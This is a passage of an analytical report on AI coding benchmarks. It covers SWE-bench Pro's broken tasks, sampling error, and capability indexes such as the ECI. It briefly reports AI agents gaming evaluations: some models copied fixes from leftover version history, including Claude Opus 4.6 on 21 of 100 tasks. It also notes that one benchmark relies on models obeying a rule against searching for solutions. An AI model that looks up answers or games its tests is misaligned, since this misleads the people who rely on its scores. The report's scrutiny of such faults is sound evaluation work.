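OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, had built it to be harder and less contaminated. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, 731 tasks are public and come from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share their own. Scale hoped this would deter AI developers from training on it. Another 276 tasks come from start-ups' private code, and Scale keeps the remaining 858 to itself.

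The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI audited those tasks and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

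Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions make correct solutions fail, while other tests check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Because the faults can lower or raise a score, a reader can't correct it by subtracting 30%.

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes and 144 failures. By the engineers' count, 482 of the tasks are valid. If all 144 failures were on valid tasks, the model passed 338 of the 482, or 70%. If all of them were on broken tasks, it passed every valid one. Its success rate on valid tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A rival with a published score of 75% could have passed anywhere from 62% to 100% of the valid tasks, so the published scores don't show which model is better at them.

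The same arithmetic suggests some passes are suspect. With only 482 valid tasks, a model with 587 passes must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was weak tests. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the tests or the description should have made it hard for an honest solver to pass.

Some of those may be good guesses, and a few may come from memory. However, OpenAI found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Models could also look up the answer. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, describes a report from March that the test environments contained each project's full version history, including the fix. The person who filed the report saw Claude Opus 4.6 exploit this on 21 of 100 tasks with one popular scaffold. According to The Decoder's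 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions this way.

Results on private code are a useful check on contamination. In Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboards, GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the private ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which ran in the same scaffold, drops only from 51.9% to 47.1% and so overtakes it. Harder private code could lower both scores, but it doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.4 loses about three times as many points. The private scores have margins of error of about six points, so the change in order could be due to chance.

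Morph also reports that Scale released a checked public set of 642 tasks in September. That set has only 89 fewer tasks than the old one, although OpenAI considered at least 200 broken. Scale must have repaired many tasks or disagreed with OpenAI about them, and until it explains which, the new set needs the same checks as the old one.

### Benchmarks with headroom in late 2026

Five benchmarks still have clear headroom and have published results from someone other than the developers of the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* covers complex command-line work. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, requires models to rebuild whole programs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tests changes to large, unfamiliar codebases. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), from the coding platform company Replit, tests building web products. CoDesignBench, led by Alibaba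 researchers and described in Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), tests edits to existing applications.

| Benchmark | Task type | Tasks | Scoring | Best scores | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work in software, science, security, hardware and other fields | 66 | Programs check the files that the agent leaves behind | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% | Few tasks, all public; version 4.1 has since corrected the scorers |
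| MirrorCode | Rebuilding a program without its source code | 30 (15 programs, two languages each) | Output must match the original on every test | Claude Opus 4.7 56% in June, in an earlier configuration | Few programs, most of them open source |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Change requests written by engineers for open-source projects | 100 | Partial credit on weighted criteria | Claude Opus 5.5 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% | Its author chose the tasks for being hard for current models |
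| ViBench 2.0 | Building web products through successive requests | 17 products | A browser agent runs every test plan, and all must pass | At most 65% | Very few products |
| CoDesignBench | Edits that had given real users trouble | 273 | All hidden acceptance criteria must be met | GPT-6 Astra 26.4%, Claude Opus 5 18.3% | Over-represents requests that earlier agents handled badly; Alibaba also makes one of the models |

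The scores are not comparable across rows, partly because the scoring rules differ. On CoDesignBench, GPT-6 Astra met an average of 69.9% of the acceptance criteria, but it met all of them on only 26.4% of tasks. It earned a similar 63.7% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit. On 80 of that benchmark's 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. For a team that needs finished work, the share of tasks completed in full is more useful than the average score.

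All-or-nothing scoring can also restore headroom to a saturated test. The strongest models pass up to 98% of ViBench's test plans. ViBench has 544 plans for 17 products, or 32 per product on average, and a model with an independent 98% chance of passing each plan would pass all 32 only 52% of the time. However, the browser agent's scoring mistakes accumulate just as quickly. If it wrongly failed 1% of plans, more than a quarter of perfect products would fail. Catasta says that Replit validated the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable, and anyone building a similar test would need to do the same.

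MirrorCode is even stricter. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which it never sees during development. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions count as failures because they failed one of the 2,001 tests.

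Each attempt on Epoch's current leaderboard may run for up to seven days and process up to 10 billion tokens. The limits were different at launch, when The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56%, so the two sets of scores can't be ranked together. Models may also have seen the original programs' code in training, because most of the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of success, though it may have helped.

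The way Pigott chose the tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE could favour newer models. Suppose a benchmark builder keeps the tasks that model A fails. Some of those failures are bad luck, and others reflect weaknesses particular to A. Model B, which wasn't used in the selection, will look better against A than it would on a random sample. The paper's other precautions are good. Pigott has released only 24 of the 100 tasks, and nearly half of them come with deliberately lazy or dishonest solutions that the scorer must reject.

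Terminal-Bench has the best record of published corrections. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents tested hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Faulty tasks may therefore affect scores more than they affect a broad ranking. A few faulty tasks can still easily reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied.

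Version 3.0 replaced these with 74 harder tasks and separated the models better. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had been 4.9 points apart on version 2.1. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports a gap of 12.7 points. For version 4.0, the maintainers repaired 19 of the 74 tasks and removed eight:

- two that the latest models solved every time;
- two that models refused to do;
- two whose solutions had become public;
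- two with other unresolved faults.

They also gave every task an eight-hour limit, so leading models rarely run out of time. One weakness is that agents have internet access during the test. The instructions tell them not to search for solutions, which the maintainers say is surprisingly effective, but this depends on the model obeying.

Developers' launch announcements are a poor guide to choosing benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the tests in OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra and remarks that such selections make the new model look good. The list includes a science version of Terminal-Bench but not Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Artificial Analysis ranked the model third.

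### How large a lead has to be

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads GPT-6.2 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 3.1 points, or two tasks. Even much larger leads are uncertain on a benchmark this small. For example, Anthropic reports 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, a lead of 8.5 points.

The 66 tasks are a small sample of all the tasks that someone could have written for this benchmark. Another sample would give different scores. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this sampling error, is

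SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Opus 5.5 this is √(0.664 × 0.336 / 66), or 5.8 points, and for Astra it is 6.1 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5.8² + 6.1²) ≈ 8.4 points

With 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 6.8 points. The lead is about one standard error, and a 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −8 to +25 points. On this calculation, Astra could easily be the better model.

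Repeating the test adds little information, because runs on the same task tend to give the same result, as they did in METR's data. The error margins that Snorkel AI publishes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 reflect variation between runs. They leave out the error from choosing these 66 tasks instead of others, which is usually larger.

Comparing the models task by task helps. The calculation above overstates the error in the lead because, as with time horizons, an unlucky sample of hard tasks lowers both models' scores. Only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails are evidence of which is better.

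Let b be the share of tasks that only Opus 5.5 passes, and c the share that only Astra passes. The lead is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Rounded to whole tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 44 of 66 and Astra 38, a lead of six tasks or 9.1 points. The same totals can arise from very different numbers of disagreements:

| Only Opus 5.5 passes | Only Astra passes | Standard error of the lead | Lead ÷ standard error |
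|---|---|---|---|
| 19 tasks | 13 tasks | 8.5 points | 1.1 |
| 13 tasks | 7 tasks | 6.7 points | 1.4 |
| 9 tasks | 3 tasks | 5.1 points | 1.8 |
| 6 tasks | 0 tasks | 3.5 points | 2.6 |

The first row is close to what would happen if the two models' successes were independent. Real models are probably nearer the third row. A ratio of 1.8 means that Opus 5.5 would lead in about 96% of random draws from the tasks, just enough to pass the test for a reasonably safe ranking. But with so few disagreements, this method somewhat overstates how safe the ranking is. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin flip, and Opus 5.5 would still win at least nine of the twelve about 7% of the time.

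When a tester has run each task several times, they can subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each task, then divide the standard deviation of the 66 differences by √66 to get the standard error.

A buyer needs the results for each task, not just a published total, preferably from one tester who ran both models in the same way. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 60%, 2.1 points above Anthropic's figure, a difference of between one and two tasks. Using that score would cut Opus 5.5's lead to 6.4 points, but it would mix results from two test setups.

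More tasks reduce the standard error further. On CoDesignBench, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 8.1 points, close to the 8.5-point gap in the Terminal-Bench example. With 273 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points even without pairing, so the lead is 2.3 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. At Terminal-Bench's scores, an 8.5-point lead would need about 260 tasks to reach two standard errors without pairing, or about 100 with pairing if the models disagreed as rarely as in the third row.

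MirrorCode and ViBench can show that models have become able to complete large projects, but they have too few tasks to rank two models of similar ability. MirrorCode's leaderboard has 30 tasks, but these are closer to 15 independent ones because each program appears in two languages and the two versions are similar problems. A score near 50% therefore has a standard error of up to 13 points. On ViBench, which has 17 products, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points.

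### Likeness to the work

Even a large, well-audited benchmark may test the wrong kind of work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes tasks in hardware design, music scoring and scientific analysis as well as coding, so the model with the best total may not be the best programmer. ExpertCrowd-SWE is closer to ordinary development, with a typical request of 148 words and a typical reference solution that changes 471 lines. Results can also differ greatly within one benchmark. On CoDesignBench, GPT-6 Astra completed 41% of the small edits that involved images, recordings or documents, but only 17.9% of the edits across a whole codebase. A team should use the score on the tasks that match its own work, although a smaller group of tasks has a larger sampling error.

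A company with enough old code can build its own test. The data company Snowflake made one from 65 changes that its engineers had already reviewed and accepted. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that Snowflake's main codebase has 63,000 source files, mostly in Java and C++, compared with about 3,000 in a typical SWE-bench project. Agents passed 80% of attempts at Java-only changes but 55% of attempts at changes that spanned both languages. A Python-only benchmark would not have revealed this difference.

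Because Snowflake's code is private, models are also less likely to have seen the solutions. But a private benchmark can saturate too. Snowflake's best agent, using Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so by that measure only three tasks could distinguish it from a better agent. Measuring the share of single attempts that pass leaves more room for improvement, and choosing harder changes would too.

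The hidden tests may not be enough to judge the code by. Artificial Analysis also runs FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

### How long a new benchmark lasts

OpenAI decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and the benchmark had already been losing its usefulness for the last six. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted only five months. The best model's score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The odds of success therefore rose by a factor of about 13, from 0.30 to 4.1, doubling roughly every two months.

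At that pace, the best score on a benchmark would rise from 25% to 90% in about ten months, and from 60% to 90% in five or six. The best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was 67.2% in late November 2026, would reach 90% around mid-April 2027. The best model would then fail six or seven of the 66 tasks, and some of those failures might be scoring errors.

The true lifespan could be somewhat longer, because some of the rise on SWE-bench Pro came from models looking up the solutions. But scores on other benchmarks have also risen quickly. On ViBench's public products, one family of models went from 3% to 53% in three releases.

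In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch's Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski say saturation is less alarming than it seems, partly because AI can help people make new tests faster. Terminal-Bench's maintainers keep replacing tasks instead of starting again, and they now number versions so that users can tell which results remain valid. Testers must run the models again when the first digit changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, but can rescore saved results when only the second changes, as from 4.0 to 4.1. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but a team that wants to compare next year's model with today's must keep access to today's model or save its results on tasks that will stay in the set.

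## Combining benchmarks into one capability index

A team that tracks models for several years will have to change benchmarks more than once, and scores on the old and new benchmarks aren't comparable. A capability index addresses this by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, which lets the team compare even two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Benchmarks can be combined into one capability index when some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose a 2023 model took only an easy benchmark and a 2026 model took only a hard one. If a 2025 model got middling scores on both, its results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to put all three models on one scale. When the hard benchmark saturates, a harder one can be added to measure newer models, provided that some models have informative scores on both. The index can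 therefore remain useful after all its original benchmarks have saturated. The main example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

### The model behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score rises roughly in line with its ability while a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for it, and levels off near 0% and 100%. This leads to the item-response formula that BRIDGE applies to single tasks, here applied to whole benchmarks:

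score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% if its capability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 98% if it is four units higher.

A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most, so the slope is steep.

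A model must gain 4.4/α units to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with slope α. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the best models would take about eight years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and about one year if the slope were 8.

The time horizon is also an application of item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, but it ties ability to how long tasks take humans, much as the Lexile Framework gives reading ability an interpretable scale. The ECI has no such link to an outside quantity, so it can include benchmarks whose tasks nobody has timed. But its numbers mean little on their own, and converting them to task lengths takes a further step.

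The paper's dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about seven scores per model and a fifth of all possible pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then takes a few seconds to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

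### A worked example

Take three models and two benchmarks. X is the oldest model and Z the newest, and the easy benchmark is saturated for Z.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | 98% | 73% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0. Turning the formula round gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

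X scores 50% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 0 without needing a result on the hard benchmark. Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. Y also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, and the difficulty is 3. Z scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at 4.

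Z's score on the easy benchmark is consistent with this, since a capability of 4 predicts 98%, but the score adds almost no information. A score of 98% implies a capability of 3.9, and 99% implies 4.6, so getting one more task in a hundred right raises the estimate by 0.7. On the hard benchmark, going from 73% to 74% raises it by only 0.05.

The fitting method limits the effect of such an unreliable estimate. Suppose a few scoring errors cut Z's result on the easy benchmark to 95%. That score alone would put Z at 2.9, but the best fit to all five scores still puts it at 3.9. Near the top of the curve, even a large change in capability barely changes the predicted score, so lowering Z's estimate would barely improve the fit to the easy benchmark. That benchmark remains useful for comparing X with Y.

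The distance between X and Z depends almost entirely on Y, the only model with informative scores on both benchmarks. If a tester reran Y on the hard benchmark with a better scaffold and Y scored 38%, Y's capability would be only half a unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The estimated difficulty would fall to 2.5 and Z's estimated capability to about 3.5, even though nobody had retested Z.

### Fixing the scale

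As in BRIDGE, the scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch rescales these numbers for the ECI to make them easier to read. Choosing values for any two models fixes a scale. For example, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 would make each of the paper's units worth about 24 points and put GPT-4 at 125. Because the zero is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 166 is four points ahead of one at 162 but not 2% more capable.

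Published values also change when Epoch adds data. Each new score can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, and therefore the estimated capability of every model that took it, as happened to Z. The changes are likely to be largest for new, very hard benchmarks, where all the scores are near the bottom of the curve. At a slope of 1, a score of 3% instead of 2% shifts the estimated difficulty by 0.4 units. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimate improves once some models score near 50%.

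Values from different editions of the index may come from different fits, so anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same edition and record its date.

The paper's error bars show how tightly the benchmark scores constrain each model's capability estimate. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability until the overall fitting error had risen by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. The bars don't give the probability that a different selection of benchmarks would reverse the order of two models. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at the frontier, so a small change in the estimates could reverse the order of two of them.

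### A separate index for software

In the paper's table, Claude Opus 4 has a capability of 2.26, slightly below the 2.29 of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. A programming team should not choose between them on that basis. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the fit's predictions and found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for image tasks.

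Epoch's SWE-ECI covers only software engineering benchmarks, and it reverses the order of two leading models. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 166 | 164 | Astra by 2 |
| SWE-ECI | 164 | 167 | Fable 5.1 by 3 |

Astra also set a record of 170 on Math-ECI, the version for mathematics, which helps explain how it can lead overall while trailing in software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has an ECI of 162, four points below Astra's. A buyer who wants a coding model and reads only the ECI would rank Astra above Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 scores higher on Epoch's own software measure.

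Only scores in the same row can be safely compared. Separately fitted indexes have different zeros and units unless the publisher aligns them, so Astra's scores of 164 on SWE-ECI and 166 on the ECI don't by themselves show that it is weaker at software than at other work.

Fable 5.1's three-point lead is less certain than the table suggests. Because the scores are rounded, the difference could be anything from two to four points. An index limited to software also has fewer benchmarks to draw on, so each counts for more, and which model leads depends on which ones are included. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Astra at 59% and Fable 5.1 at 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the two tie at 62 on its Coding Agent Index.

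Suppose, as a made-up example, that an index averages six software benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 12, 8, 5, 1, −2 and −6 points. The average lead is 3 points, barely more than its standard error of 2.7 points (the standard deviation of 6.6 points divided by √6). Dropping the benchmark that most favours Fable 5.1 would cut the lead to 1.2 points, and dropping the one that most favours Astra would raise it to 4.8.

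The best way to check a real index is to resample whole benchmarks, rather than the tasks within one benchmark, and refit the index to each sample. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so a team with the scores can do this itself. It should at least check which benchmarks each model was tested on and how wide the published interval is. The same checks apply to MCI, another modelled measure, whose method Kinniment and colleagues describe in appendix C of METR's November post.

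### Averaging chosen tests

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. It chooses a set of tests and averages each model's results, without estimating how hard the tests are. The scores it published in September for its Coding Agent Index show the arithmetic:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% |
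| Plain average | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Published index | 62 | 55 |

The plain average matches the published index to within rounding, but it hides that Astra did worse than its predecessor on DeepSWE. Astra still ranks higher under any reasonable choice of weights, since DeepSWE would need about 77% of the total weight to bring the two models level. Astra also ties with Fable 5.1, but a small change in the weights would put one of them ahead unless they scored the same on every test.

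The broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also covers science, office work and factual knowledge. Its makers changed it twice within about a week in September, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | New tests added, GPQA Diamond dropped |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA added |

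Astra's index score fell by eight points and Fable 5.1's by thirteen, though neither model had changed. The index had dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which every strong model scores highly, and added harder tests, which lowered every model's average.

How replacing tests changes the gap between two models depends on which tests are added. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, suppose both models score 95% on one test, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces it. Astra's 59% would lower its average by 3.6 points, while Fable 5.1's 52% would lower its average by 4.3. Astra led all models on both tests that version 4.3 added, which helps explain why it caught up. Fable 5.1 remained stronger on knowledge and scientific computing.

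The new selection is probably better, since it replaces a saturated test with tests that still separate the models. It also relies more on private tests, whose share rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. Developers can't easily train on these, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults either. Comparing Fable 5.1's 57 from version 4.2 with Astra's 53 from version 4.3 would show a four-point lead that doesn't exist. Scores within version 4.3 are comparable. Claude Opus 5 has 51 and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has 47, so Astra gained six points.

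The ECI's method handles a hard new test better than an average does because it estimates the test's difficulty. A low score on the test doesn't lower a model's estimated capability if other models of similar strength also score low. But readers can recompute an average from its parts and see which test caused a change. An average also needs every model's result on every test, which encourages its publisher to run the models itself instead of collecting existing scores.

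### Where an index misleads

A single number works best when models' skills rise together, and to a large extent they do. Ho and colleagues' fit explains 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These percentages come from the same scores used to make the fit, so they somewhat overstate its accuracy. The remaining variation includes the specialisation that matters to a buyer, such as Claude's strength in code.

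An index also has the limits of its benchmarks, many of which are biased, like the time horizon, towards work that a program can check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three metrics that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR warns that the same bias may make Anthropic's internal index overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An index can also rank models correctly even if none of them is good enough for the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work in November, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

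Missing scores can also bias the index. Item-response models can estimate capability from any subset of benchmarks, which the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list among the method's strengths, but an unrepresentative subset skews the estimate. Suppose a model's results on three benchmarks, taken separately, imply capabilities of 5, 4 and 3. Its overall capability should be about 4. If its developer never publishes the worst result, the fit uses only the other two and puts the model at about 4.5. Ho and colleagues require at least four benchmarks, which makes it harder to inflate the estimate through selective reporting but doesn't prevent it. Two models are easier to compare if their estimates use the same benchmarks.

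The available scores may come from different test setups. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and collects the rest from outside sources, which generally use different scaffolds for different models. The fit treats all these scores alike. If one developer tunes its scaffold and a rival's model runs in a plain one, part of the measured difference in capability comes from the scaffolds. Scores from a single tester can also vary with the scaffold. Artificial Analysis reports 59% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its Intelligence Index and 56% in its Coding Agent Index, where the model runs in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. That three-point difference is almost half of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the same test.

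Saturated tests distort an index most when it is a plain average of scores. If five of ten tests are saturated, a 10-point lead on the other five shrinks to 5 points in the index. In an item-response model, a saturated test has little effect on the estimates for the strongest AI systems, provided that the test's score curve levels off at 100%.

Faulty tasks break that condition. In the worked example, suppose a fifth of the hard benchmark's tasks were impossible, so that no model could score above 80%. Z's 73% would then be 91% of the valid tasks, and Y's 27% would be 34%. With these corrected scores, Z's index is about 5 instead of 4. The order of the models doesn't change, but the uncorrected index understates Z's lead over Y by a third. It would therefore make progress look slower as the best models approached 80%.

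Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom of the curve. A model with no relevant ability can score about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test by guessing, and that score counts as evidence of some ability under the basic formula.

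## Choosing between task length, benchmark score and index points

A time horizon, a benchmark score and an index value can all come from the same test results, and they usually rank models in much the same order. The choice between them depends on what you want to conclude beyond the ranking.

Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which one scores higher. If model A beats model B on a fair test, it still scores higher after you take logarithms of the scores or replace them with ranks. Order is also enough to measure a lead in time. If a rival's model first reaches 70% nine months after the leader's, the rival is nine months behind at that level, whatever scale the test uses.

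It is harder to measure how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is getting faster, because both require a scale with equal steps. A ten-point gain must mean the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top, just as going from 10 to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 to 30 °C. To show what work a model can do, a score must be linked to something people already understand, such as hours of human work, and an ECI of 166 has no such link.

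### Why the steps may not be equal

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. The distance between two scores is meaningful only if the score tracks the tested skill very closely and that skill is almost the same as the capability people care about. When either match is looser, the scores preserve the order of the systems but not the distances between them. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better.

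Benchmark percentages don't have a real unit, because the next ten points may be much easier or harder to gain than the last ten. Elo ratings, which chess players use, do have one, the odds of winning. But a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not a thousand times better at programming.

The distances between models on the ECI depend on the curve the method assumes. On any benchmark, the logistic curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data as well. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the benchmark scores determine only the order of the models. The ECI values also contain little beyond that order, since their correlation with the models' ranks is about 0.97. Ranks are a poor measure of progress, because a company could climb a hundred places by splitting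 one upgrade into a hundred small releases.

Lewis also suspects that new benchmarks have distorted the trend. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models released around the same time. Epoch AI had fitted several curves to four metrics and compared how well they predicted unseen data. Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Lewis thinks the change in benchmarks could have produced some of that acceleration, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

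The time horizon has a real unit and a real zero. Lewis objects that human time itself grows exponentially with difficulty. A doctoral exam question might take a mathematics student an hour and a layperson many weeks of study, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times more capable. On METR's suite, passing another 6% of the tasks, about 14 of the 228, roughly doubles the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* likewise found that accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone predicts the trend. The horizon's exponential growth could therefore reflect how long people take on hard tasks.

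Measuring capability in hours of task length also has an odd consequence. After METR's correction, the 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. By this measure, the 426-minute gain from that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

### The same scores on three scales

A made-up example shows how much the choice of scale matters. Seven models, released six months apart, attempt a large set of tasks that each take a person one hour. The log-odds are ln(score / (1 − score)), which rise linearly with ability in an item-response model. The last column uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.69, which makes the odds of success equal to the horizon divided by the task's length.

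| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | −3 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 12% | 7 | −2 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 27% | 15 | −1 | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 50% | 23 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 73% | 23 | 1 | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| 6 | 88% | 15 | 2 | 7 hours 23 minutes |
| 7 | 95% | 7 | 3 | 20 hours |

Progress speeds up and then slows down when measured in percentages, but it is steady in log-odds. It accelerates so sharply in hours that the last upgrade adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

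A score that rises steadily in percentage points can also appear to accelerate in log-odds. If the best score goes from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at equal intervals, the gains in log-odds are 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81, so the pace seems to double.

Anyone who claims that progress has sped up should plot the scores both as percentages and as log-odds, because a bend that appears on only one scale is weak evidence of a speedup. The log-odds plot needs extra caution near 0% or 100%, where a few scoring errors can move it a long way.

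### The case for human time

This criticism matters less for human time than for the other scales, because the main use of human time doesn't require equal steps in ability. Companies already plan and pay for software work by the hour, so a time horizon gives them a rough idea of which jobs a model can attempt, even if the step from one hour to two isn't the same size as the step from two to three.

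Task length also connects tests that have nothing else in common. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks used to saturate one after another, so none could show a long trend. No single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measuring tasks by how long they take people made it possible to plot both models on one chart.

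In a July 2026 survey of metrics for METR, Tom Cunningham writes that comparing models with people helps to generalise results to entirely new tasks. For example, a manager can guess how long a new job would take an engineer before any model has tried it. But he expects many human-based benchmarks to stop being useful as models become very good.

Doublings might even be equal steps in something real. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats a long task as a sequence of steps, each of which adds to the risk of failure. In the simplest version of this idea, a model completes each step with probability q, independently of the others, and so completes n steps with probability qⁿ. It has an even chance of finishing when

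n = ln 0.5 / ln q

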